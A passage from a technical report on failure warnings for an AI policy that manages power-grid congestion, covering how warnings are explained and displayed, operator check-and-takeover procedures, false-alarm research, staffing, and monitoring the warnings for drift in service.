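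To look for a cause, engineers can repeat the line loss in the simulator with only one thing changed. If raising the output of Eastbrook power station prevents the simulated blackout, the warning can reasonably mention the flow into Eastbrook as a reason, though this only establishes the cause in the simulator.

The explanation in a warning should therefore come from the simulation. The AINETUS live test already runs a simulation, so it could probably report which power line overloads first. An operator would learn much more from that than from a threshold on *u*, which no switching action is designed to change.

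It would also help operators to know whether a warning depends mainly on current measurements or on the forecast, because that determines what to check first. *SIA* (2026), on AI that controls telecoms networks, introduces a score that separates the influence of a measurement's current value from that of its predicted trend. The score explains a policy's decisions, so engineers would have to adapt it to explain a failure predictor.

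### A probability, a level or a yes/no signal

AINETUS can output either a probability of failure or a yes/no prediction, which it prints as "FAILURE PREDICTED" or "OK". "OK" is risky because the rule covers only the loss of one line. "No failure predicted if this line trips" is longer but accurate.

The best evidence on graded levels comes from an experiment at the Politecnico di Torino, which Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*. They put 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Each of four groups had different support:

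| Group | Alarms coloured by priority | Procedures | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

Everyone worked through three faults of increasing difficulty, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In the first two, they had to restore the pressure in a tank. In the third, they had to keep a reactor from overheating during an alarm flood.

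Participants strongly preferred the coloured alarms. Group 2, which had them, rated the help it got in telling priorities apart at an average of 4.38 in the first scenario and 4.14 in the third, compared with 2.81 and 2.19 for group 1. But group 1's alarms were all white and gave no such help, so a low score was almost guaranteed. The paper also gives the rating scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 7 in another.

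Performance is better evidence than ratings. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the simulator records of 87 of the participants. Colouring the alarms made no significant difference to the error rate in the first two scenarios, but reduced it in the alarm flood (p = 0.034). That comparison involved 31 statistical tests, of which one or two would reach the 5% level by chance, so the result is not very strong. It is plausible, though, because priorities matter most when many alarms go off at once.

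The experiment did not test displaying a probability of failure, so it can't show whether "14 of 20" works better than "high". A reasonable compromise is to display a level such as "high" to attract attention, with the number underneath for operators who want it.

When an exact number is doubtful, a range may convey the uncertainty better. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI in the Torino simulator does this for control settings. One model calculates an exact setting and another calculates an interval. The participant gets the exact value only if it lies inside the interval, and otherwise gets just the interval. A failure warning could treat probabilities the same way, giving "70%" when the classifier and the simulation agree and "50 to 90%" when they don't.

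### Explanations and suggested steps

Group 4's AI detected faults early, described their possible consequences and gave a shortened list of steps. In the first two scenarios, group 4 reacted and recovered much faster than group 3, which had the full procedures on screen. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that group 4 acknowledged more alarms. The groups' error rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.176).

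This is discouraging, because failure warnings tend to come at such moments. The experiment also can't show whether the explanation helped, since group 4 got the early detection, the consequences and the shorter steps together.

Explanations and instructions may even leave people knowing less about what is going on. Abbas and colleagues compared 47 participants with and without the AI suggestions, apparently from groups 3 and 4 of the same experiment. Averaged over the three scenarios, those with the AI responded faster and reported a lower workload, but they also scored lower on situational awareness, meaning their understanding of the state of the plant. (The paper's abstract claims that awareness increased.)

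The two analyses also differ on overall performance. In Abbas and colleagues' analysis, it was lower with the AI, but in the 2025 analysis, it was higher with the AI in the first two scenarios. Including the alarm flood in the average may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

Some of the trouble came from ordinary design problems, which Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) list in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*:

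- **Missed suggestions.** Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion straight away, and many forgot to acknowledge it.
- **Apparent conflicts.** The suggestion repeated much of the on-screen procedure in a different form. Participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought that they contradicted each other, and stopped using the AI.
- **No waiting times.** Some procedures didn't state how long to wait after an action, so participants were tempted to react immediately.
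- **Similar buttons.** The buttons for closing a window and for emergency shutdown were both blue, and one participant shut down the plant by mistake.

Inconsistent wording is probably the most important problem for a failure warning to avoid. If "check first" is worded differently in the grid company's own procedure, an operator under pressure may take it for different advice. The warning should use the procedure's wording and give the expected delay before a check or action has a visible effect.

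### One screen or several

All four Torino groups had three screens, with the plant overview in the middle, details of each section on the left, and alarms and support on the right. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether one screen would be better than several.

It does suggest that moving information onto a screen helps only a little. Group 3, with on-screen procedures, responded faster than group 2 in the first scenario (p = 0.029), but had few other advantages. *Human factors in alarm response procedures* (Amazu, Mcgrory and colleagues, 2024) compared paper and on-screen procedures in 46 participants, probably the same two groups. Those who used paper preferred it and had slightly better situational awareness.

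Grid control rooms already have many screens and separate applications, which LF Energy's slides describe as fragmented work. A separate window for failure warnings would add to the fragmentation. According to its LF Energy project page, AINETUS connects to OperatorFabric, an existing open-source platform for operator notifications. AINETUS's own interface also shows notifications about risks alongside the AI's suggestions. This suits recommendation warnings because an operator who looks at a doubtful recommendation will see the warning at the same time.

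A good layout may still fail if it doesn't fit the way operators work. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* reports a trial in which a display's effectiveness could depend on how operators responded to alarms, including whether they narrowed the list to one equipment area. A grid company should therefore test the warning display with its own operators, using the routine they will follow on shift.

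## What the operator should do when a warning appears

Most warnings call for a check, and only a few justify taking over from the policy. After a recommendation warning, the operator can hold back the action and examine it. A contingency warning may come with no action to hold back, and the operator has to check whether the grid can withstand losing the line.

### When the current recommendation is doubtful

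1. Hold the recommendation and work out how long it can wait. If a line is already overloaded, protection equipment may disconnect it within minutes, so waiting is risky too.
2. Check the measurements behind it. The power flowing into a substation should roughly match the power flowing out, and a reading that breaks this balance may be faulty.
3. Simulate the recommendation in the company's usual power-flow software. Repeat the calculation with a different forecast, for example with 10% more and 10% less wind.
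4. Run the same calculation for the alternatives, including the next action on the AI's list, redispatch and doing nothing.
5. Accept the recommendation if it stays within the limits in every run. Replace it if an alternative does clearly better. If nothing works, or half the available time has gone, call a senior operator.

Step 3 uses different forecasts because a check that uses the policy's own forecast repeats any error in it. Fuxjäger and colleagues found that their switching actions sometimes backfired when the wind forecast was wrong, and they suggest building a test like this into the operator's tool. Their demonstration already lets the operator simulate each recommended action before confirming it. They say operators have anywhere from a few minutes to several hours to act, and the AI produces its list in under three seconds, so nearly all of that time is left for checking.

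Redispatch is often a good replacement for a doubtful switching action, though it costs more. Fuxjäger and colleagues compared the two on simulated days with congestion. Redispatch alone left 0.7% of the congestion, switching alone left 5.2%, and a mixture left about 0.4%. However, the simulation didn't include sudden line losses, which leave less time to call power stations.

### When the policy would fail after a line loss

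1. Simulate the loss of the line with the latest measurements, first with no response and then with the responses an operator could make.
2. If the loss would push other equipment past its limits, follow the company's rules for a grid that is not N-1 secure. These apply whatever the AI would do.
3. Write down a manual plan for the loss, with the actions in order, the people to call and the time each action takes.
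4. If the plan would take too long after the loss, secure the grid now, for instance by raising a power station's output or changing the topology.
5. When the warning expires, repeat the simulation or cancel the plan.

Operators already work to deadlines for events that haven't happened. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reproduces part of an operations manual for a simulated grid. The operator has 15 minutes to correct the problem if a simulated line loss would take the voltage anywhere on the grid below 92% of its normal value, and 30 minutes if it would take the voltage above 110%. The operator may cut off consumers only when the voltage would fall below 90% or a transfer limit would be broken, and then only if the voltage might collapse.

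They also describe how an operator would work through one such case, in which losing a line would reduce the voltage to 80%. The operator looks for nearby equipment that could support the voltage and finds none. The nearest power station is offline but available, so the operator asks it to start. That isn't enough, so the operator finally cuts off some consumers at one substation. A manual plan for a contingency warning could have the same form.

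Whether to secure the grid in advance depends partly on cost. In the earlier example of the line between Northfield and Eastbrook, the chance of losing the line within the hour was 1 in 240, and a blackout followed in 70% of simulated losses. If a blackout costs €10 million:

```
expected cost of doing nothing:   1/240 * 70% * 10,000,000  =  about 29,000
if a manual plan would prevent half of these blackouts:        about 15,000
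```

The plan takes only the operator's time and saves about €15,000 on average. Securing the grid as well is worthwhile only if it costs less than the remaining €15,000 for that hour. This calculation can help an operator choose between permitted options, but it doesn't override the N-1 rules.

### A timeline for a warning one hour ahead

Suppose that at 17:00 the system warns that the policy will probably fail to relieve an overload, and that a blackout could follow at about 18:00. The operator's best alternative is to have a power station raise its output. The latest time to decide comes from counting backwards (the durations here are assumptions, and a company would use its own):

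```
expected failure                                          18:00
  margin for error                          5 minutes
  checking that the action has worked       5 minutes
  power station raises its output          20 minutes
  telephoning and agreeing the change      10 minutes
latest time to decide on redispatch                       17:20
```

If redispatch doesn't work, the fallback is a switching action that the operator has already simulated. It takes five minutes to carry out and five to check, so with the same margin the operator has to start it by 17:45.

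| Time | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| 17:00 | Holds the recommendation and tells colleagues who is handling the warning |
| 17:05 | Checks the measurements and the forecast, and asks the power station to stand by |
| 17:10 | Simulates the recommendation and doing nothing |
| 17:15 | Simulates redispatch and the fallback |
| **17:20** | **Latest time to decide on redispatch** |
| 17:25 | Settles the change with the power station |
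| 17:30 | Output starts to rise |
| 17:35 | Compares the line loading with the simulation |
| 17:40 | Decides whether the fallback is needed |
| **17:45** | **Latest time to start the fallback** |
| 17:50 | Checks the result of the redispatch or the fallback |
| 17:55 | Margin for error |
| 18:00 | Expected time of failure |

Calling the power station early takes little effort and gains time. If the station has agreed to the change in principle by 17:20, the operator can wait until almost 17:30 to decide. If the check is unfinished by then, a senior operator should decide.

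In this example, a warning 35 minutes ahead would come too late for redispatch and leave only the fallback, although Marot and colleagues treated that lead time as ideal in the 2021 competition. The expected time of failure is also uncertain. If the failure could come as early as 17:45, the deadline for redispatch moves to 17:05, before the operator has simulated anything. The system should base the deadline on the earliest likely time of failure.

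### TenneT's patterns for different amounts of time

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes patterns for how operators and an AI could share the work when they have minutes, hours or a day to act. As congestion approaches, forecasts improve but operators have less time. The patterns are based on two sessions in TenneT's control room, where operators explained their reasoning aloud.

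| | Real time | Same day | Day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Low | Medium | High |
| Result | One plan | Several plans for use in stages | Groups of plans for different forecasts |
| Operator's part | Narrows the search and carries out the plan | Weighs cost against risk and adjusts the plans | Looks for patterns across forecasts |
| AI's part | Finds a remedy quickly | Recalculates within the operator's limits | Explores several possible futures |

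The real-time pattern applies when a component has just failed. The operator looks at the existing plans for that loss, then asks the AI for a remedy that would also withstand a second loss. To get an answer quickly, the operator limits the search to one region and to less than five minutes. A manual plan from an earlier contingency warning would be useful here. If the operator has also been warned that the policy is unreliable in this situation, having the software test existing plans would be safer than asking the policy for a new one.

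With several hours available, the operator can build a plan in stages. The operator fixes the switching at one substation, has the AI optimise a second, and repeats the process if congestion remains. The AI then keeps recalculating with new forecasts and alerts the operator if the plan stops working. The operator could respond to a recommendation warning in the same way, keeping the parts of the recommendation that pass the check and replacing the rest.

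A day ahead, the forecasts may disagree about where congestion will appear. In Koster and colleagues' example, the operator picks two of four forecasts, gets strategies for each, and has the AI test each set against the other forecast. Even with a plan that works for both, the operator waits to carry it out. The operator should use a warning this early to prepare, because the forecast behind it may change several times before the event.

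These patterns are design proposals, and Koster and colleagues did not test whether they lead to better decisions. TenneT's GridOptions tool gives operators information and recommendations, but operators can't yet send it new limits and get a revised answer.

### When taking over helps

Taking over means that the operator stops following the policy and manages the problem without it. This reduces the number of failures only if the operator is more likely to succeed than the policy *in the situations that trigger warnings*:

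```
p = chance that the policy fails, given the warning (the precision)
a = chance that the operator succeeds where the policy would fail
b = chance that the operator succeeds where the policy would succeed

policy succeeds:     1 - p
operator succeeds:   s = p * a + (1 - p) * b

take over if         s > 1 - p
which is the same as p * a > (1 - p) * (1 - b)
```

The left side of the last line is the share of warnings in which the operator prevents a failure. The right side is the share in which the operator causes a failure that the policy would have avoided.

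The estimated precision for the winner of the 2021 competition is 6%, so the policy still succeeds after 94% of warnings. Taking over after every warning therefore helps only if the operator succeeds more than 94% of the time. Suppose the operator can prevent half of the policy's failures but makes a serious mistake in 5% of the cases where the policy would have succeeded. Over 100 warnings, taking over every time would prevent 3 failures and cause 4.7, so the operator would do better to ignore the warnings.

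Checking first changes this result. Suppose the check finds a problem in 90% of the cases where the policy would fail, and wrongly finds one in 10% of the others:

| Result of the check, per 100 warnings | Policy would fail | Policy would succeed | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem found | 5.4 | 9.4 | 36% |
| No problem found | 0.6 | 84.6 | 0.7% |

If the check finds a problem, the operator now needs to succeed only 64% of the time to do better than the policy. The same operator who did harm by always taking over would prevent 2.7 failures and cause about 0.5 by taking over only in these cases. The check must add new information, because repeating the warning system's simulation with the same forecast will usually confirm false alarms as well as true ones.

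The rule so far treats all failures as equally bad and taking over as free. With *q* as the operator's chance of failing (1 - *s*):

```
take over if
  p * cost of a failure under the policy
      >  q * cost of a failure under the operator  +  cost of taking over
```

If every failure costs €10 million and taking over costs €50,000 in redispatch, then at a precision of 6%, taking over saves money on average only if the operator's chance of failing is below 5.5%, a slightly stricter limit than before. But an operator may fail less badly than the policy, for example by cutting off one town for an hour instead of losing a whole region. If the operator's failures cost only €1 million each, the limit rises to 55%.

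That last result is arithmetically correct, but acting on it would be questionable. It would mean cutting off a town 55 times to avoid six regional blackouts, and most of those cuts would be unnecessary. Because a regional blackout is worse than cutting off a town, there is good reason to have a mild fallback ready and to use it when the check confirms the danger, but not to skip the check.

The largest uncertainty is how well operators perform, since *a* and *b* are unknown for real control rooms. A company could estimate them in a training simulator by giving operators situations from both groups without telling them which group each situation belongs to.

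### How people respond to false alarms

Research distinguishes two kinds of dependence on alarms. Compliance is acting on an alarm, and reliance is taking no action when there is no alarm. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed failures mainly reduce reliance.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested this in four experiments with 256 students. The participants controlled the quality of products in a simulated chemical plant while doing other tasks. An alarm system judged each product, and its precision ranged from 10% to 90% in different groups. The results at 10% are the closest to those of a grid warning system:

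| Experiment | Response to alarms with 10% precision |
|---|---|
| No way to check an alarm | Participants acted on about 16% of alarms |
| A check that took about 8 seconds | They checked almost all alarms, and 98% of their decisions were right |
| A check that took about 14 seconds | Much the same |
| The 8-second check, with an extra task to do | They ignored most alarms |

Low precision therefore didn't make people ignore alarms as long as they could check them and weren't too busy. This is encouraging for a procedure built around checking, but the check in these experiments was quick and always gave the right answer, whereas a grid operator may need 20 minutes and still be unsure. In the groups with a precision of 50% or less, checking also reduced the number of other tasks participants completed by about 19%, compared with participants who couldn't check.

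When precision was high, with 70% of alarms right, participants accepted more alarms without checking them, and only 82% of their decisions were correct. Operators should therefore still check warnings after a company improves its predictor.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms can make people perform worse than having no alarm. They had 32 students steer a target with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. Some had no help, some had a perfect alarm, and others had an alarm that was right in 60% of trials. Participants took an average of 0.82 seconds to respond to a fault without help, but 1.91 seconds when there were many false alarms, probably because they looked at the gauge again before responding. This happened even though 56% of those alarms were true, which is far more than 6%.

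An alarm that missed most faults did less damage. When it did sound, participants responded as quickly as those with the perfect alarm. They steered worse than that group, apparently because they were watching the gauge for faults the alarm might miss.

In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, false alarms also made participants steer worse while the alarm was silent, so false alarms seemed to reduce reliance as well as compliance. One explanation is that people notice a false alarm immediately but may never notice a missed fault. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made the two kinds of error equally noticeable in a drone task with 68 participants (*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*). Trust then fell by a similar amount for both. Participants complied less with the aid that gave false alarms and relied less on the one that missed dangers.

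Other results are less consistent. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018), which used simulated baggage screening, found no general difference between the effects of false alarms and misses. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both high- and low-reliability warnings. Researchers also rarely repeat each other's experiments. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)* (2025) found that only 8.6% of the *Human Factors* studies it examined set out to replicate earlier work, and about three quarters of those shared an author with the original.

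The evidence is good enough to expect that frequent false alarms will slow operators down or lead them to ignore some warnings, but not to say how many a grid operator will tolerate. A commonly cited limit is a reliability of about 75%, from a literature review by Wickens and Dixon (2007). *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* cites the review for the finding that people may keep depending on an aid below that limit, even when they would do better to ignore it. The limit is hard to apply to rare failures, since the 2021 winner judged 99.6% of time steps correctly and still about 94% of its alarms were false.

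### When there is no warning

Operators may treat the absence of a warning as approval of the recommendation, especially when they are busy. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, participants checked about 40% of the products that passed without an alarm when 7% of those products were faulty. When participants also had an extra task to do, they checked only about 9%.

On a grid, the absence of a warning is right far more often than a warning is. If the earlier predictor is correct 87% of the time and a failure is ahead at 1% of moments, "no warning" is correct 99.85% of the time. An operator then has almost no reason to check when there is no warning, but the predictor misses 13% of the moments before a failure.

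Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) called this kind of over-trust "misuse". *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises later research that found people pay less attention to whatever an automated system monitors for them. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes over-reliance as a recognised cause of bad outcomes, including operators failing to react. Adding a warning system could therefore make the failures it misses more dangerous.

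People also follow bad advice when nothing warns them about it. In the 2025 experiment *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants used an aid that recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right. They followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones. Making the aid more transparent didn't help significantly. Participants followed 60.6% of the wrong recommendations from the transparent version and 51.3% of those from the less transparent one.

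One remedy is to make operators review some recommendations that have no warning. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes regular forced reviews, because busy operators may otherwise start to approve everything. A grid company could pick one recommendation at random in each eight-hour shift and have the operator check it fully. A ten-minute check would take about 2% of the shift. It would also give operators practice and produce a record of how often recommendations without warnings were bad.

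### The Pacific Northwest trial

The trial at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, mentioned earlier, is one of the few in which an experienced person used an AI recommender in a realistic grid control room. The AI, called ACAT, proposed ways to deal with the possible loss of a line or transformer on a simulated grid with 118 substations. ACAT had no separate warning system.

The only participant was a research engineer with experience in real-time control rooms. He worked through seven scenarios with and without ACAT. He first tried his solution on a "study mode" console, then carried it out on a second console that represented the live grid.

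ACAT brought no measurable gain. The participant took longer with it in four scenarios and less time in three, but he solved one of those three from memory. In the shorter paper by Wenskovitch and colleagues, neither the time taken nor the number of actions differed significantly, and the participant's heart rate suggested a slightly higher mental load with ACAT.

His trust in ACAT was low. In five of the seven scenarios, he rated it between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale, and the ordinary written procedures between 3.0 and 3.3. He had practical reasons for this. ACAT often proposed cutting off consumers, even though he solved every scenario without doing so, and it rarely proposed raising generation. He also said interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem without it.

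With one participant who often ignored the advice, the trial can't show whether following it would have helped. In one scenario his solution with ACAT disturbed the grid only about half as much, but he had already solved that scenario once without it. The individual runs are more useful than the averages, and two of them bear directly on how to respond to a warning:

- In one run, he found a solution in study mode that removed every violation. On the live console, he left out one of its steps because he was confident that the rest would be enough, and some violations remained. An operator who changes a plan after checking it needs to check it again.
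- In the hardest scenario, the simulation software couldn't calculate a solution. He had to rely on the written procedures, and on ACAT when it was available. The independent check may therefore be missing when the grid is in the most trouble, so the procedure needs a version that works without it.

### Training, authority and staffing

An operator who takes over needs the skill to control the process by hand and the knowledge to diagnose what went wrong. The policy normally makes both unnecessary, and manual skill fades without use. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out this problem in industrial plants, where experienced operators could bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target.

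For grid operators, the equivalent skill is choosing a few effective switching actions and calling the right power stations in time. If the policy handles most congestion, they will get little practice. The situations left to them will also be unusually hard, because they are the ones the policy can't solve. Regular training should therefore include:

- running the simulated grid with the policy turned off
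- true and false warnings in realistic proportions, so that operators learn that most checks will find nothing wrong
- failures that come without any warning
- warnings during a busy period, when the simulation software is slow or unavailable.

Operators should also know how often the warning system is wrong. Before the main test, Manzey and colleagues gave their participants 100 practice decisions with feedback, then told them the alarm system's true error rates. A grid company could do the same with simulated weeks, and update the error rates whenever it changes the threshold.

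Any operator on duty should have the authority to hold or reject a recommendation without asking permission. This is partly because of the legal oversight duties described earlier and partly to save time. If an operator needs ten minutes to reach a manager, the latest time to decide moves ten minutes earlier. The existing rules can still apply to more drastic steps, such as cutting off consumers. The company shouldn't blame operators for holding a recommendation that turns out to be good, because at 6% precision most of the recommendations they hold will be good.

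Manzey and colleagues recommend binding instructions, rather than relying on the operator's judgement, where people can't check an alarm and a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm. Their example is collision warnings in airliners, which pilots normally have to follow. On a grid, operators might be instructed to reject the switching action and start redispatch, but only for the most serious warnings and when no simulation is available. The instruction should be safe to follow even when the warning is false, since warnings often will be.

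Staffing has to allow for the checks. If each takes 20 minutes, as in the timeline, six warnings a day take up two hours of an operator's time, and the warnings are likely to come when the control room is already busy. If the eight senior operators whom Viebahn and colleagues tested at TenneT each work 36 hours a week, one can be on duty at all times and a second about 70% of the time. During the remaining 30%, nobody at that level is free for another problem while the one on duty checks a warning.

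A company therefore shouldn't cut staff just because the policy handles most of the routine work. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* describes the same problem in security screening, where automation leaves fewer operators with more responsibility for harder decisions. The company could instead name one person on each shift to handle warnings and another to take over that person's ordinary work. If it can't spare the second person, it should raise the threshold for warnings that interrupt the operator and put the less urgent ones on a list.

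## Keeping the warnings valid in service

A warning system that passes every test can still get worse in service, even if nobody changes it or the policy, because it was trained on the policy's failures on one version of the grid and the real grid keeps changing.

### Why warnings get worse while the policy stays the same

Suppose a company builds a third identical line beside the two parallel lines from the earlier example. When one line trips, the others take over its load:

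```
each line carries 60% of its limit, then one trips

two lines:      2 * 60% / 1  =  120%   overload
three lines:    3 * 60% / 2  =   90%   within the limit
```

With two lines, it is correct to warn when each carries more than 50% of its capacity. With three, the danger starts at 67%, so the old rule gives false alarms between 50% and 67%. If engineers update the rule and the company later takes one line out for months of repairs, the updated rule fails to warn of danger in that same range.

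Drift is any change that makes the data or outcomes differ from those the system learned from. Demand drifts when electric cars and heat pumps move the evening peak. The failure rate can drift too, which changes the precision of the warnings even if the predictor detects danger as well as before.

Operators also change how they use the policy. They may check every recommendation in the first month and accept nearly all of them a year later, or start using it during maintenance that they used to handle by hand. If they reject a third of the recommendations, the grid enters situations that the training simulations never produced.

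An inaccurate grid model can do more harm than noisy measurements. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to limit solar output and consumption on a simulation of a real German local grid. With an accurate model, the policy reduced the total size of the violations of grid limits by 98.9%, and random measurement noise hardly changed that. It did worse when trained on a model whose line parameters were typically wrong by about 5%, though it still removed most violations.

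A warning system that simulates line losses also depends on its grid model. In *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021), NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, recommends keeping the model up to date and telling neighbouring companies in advance about new or removed equipment.

### A new policy needs a new warning system

In the earlier retraining example, the old policy failed in 18 of 100 scenarios and the retrained one in 14, of which 5 were new. A warning system that predicted the old policy's failures perfectly would still warn in the same 18 scenarios after retraining. The new policy fails in only 9 of them, so even though the policy has improved, the warnings' precision drops from 100% to 50% and the system misses 5 of the 14 failures.

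The company therefore has to collect failures from the new policy, retrain the classifier and any copy of the policy, and set the threshold again. It can keep the simulator, the test scenarios, the demand forecasts and the display, because none of these depends on the policy. The old warning system should be off until the new one passes its tests, because operators would judge the old system's warnings by a record that no longer applies.

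Engineers can check for updates that the supplier hasn't announced by saving 1,000 grid states with the policy's recommendations, then running the same states through the policy every week. Any difference in the recommendations suggests that the policy has changed.

### Failures that operators prevented

When an operator acts on a warning and no failure follows, the operator may have prevented one, or there may have been no failure to prevent. The operating record looks the same in both cases.

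Suppose the system gives 100 warnings, and the policy would have failed after 30 of them if nobody had acted. The true precision is 30%. Operators act on 45 warnings and prevent most of the failures behind them:

| | Policy would have failed | Policy would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Operator acts | 25 (20 prevented, 5 happen anyway) | 20 |
| Operator does not act | 5 | 50 |

A company that has only the operating record could calculate three different precisions from these cases, all wrong:

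| Method | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count only failures that happened | (5 + 5) / 100 | 10% |
| Leave out warnings that operators acted on | 5 / 55 | 9% |
| Count every warning that operators acted on as correct | (45 + 5) / 100 | 50% |

With the first method, the warnings look worse as operators get better at responding. If operators prevented all 30 failures, the measured precision would be zero. The method also overstates the share of failures that the system missed. Suppose operators prevented 20 of the 30, and another 10 failures came without a warning. The system missed 10 out of 40 failures, but it would appear to have missed half, because the record would contain only 20.

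Retraining the predictor on this record would teach it that some of the most dangerous situations are safe, because the 20 prevented failures would count as "survival" in the training data.

Hospitals have the same problem, because doctors treat the patients whom a program identifies as high-risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains that the untreated patients are then mostly low-risk, and that ignoring this can make the program falsely appear to have deteriorated. In the paper's simulations, too much trust in the program could also delay discovering that it had really deteriorated.

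The paper offers a statistical test that remains valid if doctors' decisions to treat depend only on recorded information, or if any bias in those decisions stays constant over time. Grid operators would often violate the first condition, because they act on phone calls that are not recorded in any database. They would violate the second if their trust in the warnings changed.

On a grid, simulation offers a more direct remedy:

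1. Save the complete state of the grid at every warning.
2. Afterwards, replay the case from that state with the policy running and the operator's intervention removed. Use the demand, wind and line losses that really occurred.
3. Count the warning as correct if the replay ends in failure within the warning's time limit.
4. Replay the warnings that nobody acted on as well, and compare the results with what really happened.

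In the example, accurate replays of the 45 cases would find 25 failures. Adding the 5 failures from the cases without intervention gives the true precision of 30%. The last step tests the simulator on the cases without intervention, where it should reproduce the 5 failures and 50 survivals. If it doesn't, its results for the 45 cases deserve little trust. For a contingency warning, the replay has to include the loss of the line named in the warning.

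The other remedy is a silent trial, in which operators use the policy as usual but the system records its warnings without displaying them. Operators then cannot react to the warnings, although they will still prevent some failures they notice on other screens. The trial gives a good count of warnings under real conditions but a poor estimate of missed failures, because a policy that fails once every three weeks would take about five years to produce the 90 failures needed for a reasonably precise figure. Withholding a warning of a possible blackout is also hard to justify, so the most serious warnings should still reach the operator, and engineers can replay those cases.

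Even a perfect silent trial doesn't measure how many failures the warnings would prevent. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) shows that the number of bad outcomes following a first alert is an upper limit on how many the alerts could prevent. In the example, that limit is 30, but the operators prevented 20.

### Detecting drift before failures accumulate

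Waiting for missed failures is a slow way to discover drift. Recent work on mobile networks looks for earlier signs. Ameur, Brik and Ksentini, in *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks*, monitor a policy that divides radio capacity among three kinds of service. Their index combines three comparisons with a reference period late in training, when the policy had settled down:

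- **Performance.** The Mahalanobis distance, described earlier, measures how far results such as data speed and delay are from their usual pattern.
- **Behaviour.** A second measure, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares how often each combination of state and action occurs. If a policy used to recommend switching in 20% of steps and now does so in 50%, this measure is about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 0.83 (using natural logarithms).
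- **Uncertainty.** An evidential network estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the index uses the change in its average.

```
index = 1/3 * performance + 1/3 * behaviour + 1/3 * uncertainty
```

The index includes the uncertainty term only at fixed intervals or when one of the other two terms exceeds its threshold, which saves computation. When the index exceeds its own threshold, the design calls for a simple rule-based policy to take over while the trained policy learns from recent data.

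Ameur and colleagues tested the index on three types of policy in a simulated network where conditions changed suddenly and stayed changed. It rose above its threshold soon after the change for all three. They also compared it with three existing methods:

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Share of drift detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 91% | 89% | 93% |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 81% | 76% | 83% |
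| Monitoring the environment | 72% | 79% | 63% |
| Monitoring the reward | 70% | 57% | 87% |

The combined index is clearly best here. It is about 12% more accurate than the best alternative and 30% more accurate than the worst, which doesn't match the gain of up to 23.4% given in the abstract. The index's precision would be lower in a network where drift was rare.

The three parts correlate only moderately (0.38 to 0.52), so each adds some information, and an engineer should see them separately as well as combined. If behaviour changes but performance holds steady, the policy may just be coping with a new demand pattern. Falling performance with unchanged behaviour suggests that actions which used to work no longer do.

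A grid company could not use this index as it stands, because Ameur and colleagues changed the policy's neural network to obtain the uncertainty. With a black-box policy, the company would have to estimate the uncertainty from a copy of the policy or from the distance to the training data. The performance part of the index could use overloads and redispatch costs, and the behaviour part needs only the policy's inputs and outputs.

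Slow drift is a bigger concern, since the test included only a sudden change. The program also updates its reference with current data whenever it finds no drift. If line loadings rise by 1% a month, each month looks almost like the last, and the reference rises with the loadings. A company should keep a second, fixed reference from the period when it tested the warning system.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) tested slow drift, though with image classifiers. Slow changes took about a quarter longer than sudden ones to detect (19 time units against 15) and to recover from (72 against 58). The paper also tested recurring conditions, where a system may waste effort by retraining each time a familiar pattern returns. Winter conditions recur on a grid every year, so it makes more sense to compare January with the previous January than with October.

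Researchers have not settled when drift should lead to retraining. *ADORN* (2026) proposes a program that learns when to retrain a mobile network's prediction model, instead of waiting for accuracy to cross a fixed threshold. A grid company would probably see too few cases of drift to train such a program. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), studies of trained policies for open radio networks have not yet demonstrated the whole process, from detecting drift to validating the updated policy.

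The most useful drift check for a warning system is whether its predicted probabilities still match how often failures occur. Each month, engineers can replay the situations it scored at around 20% and see whether about one in five ends in failure. If so, those warnings need no repair, even if the controller's operating conditions have changed a great deal.

### Wrong data that mislead both systems

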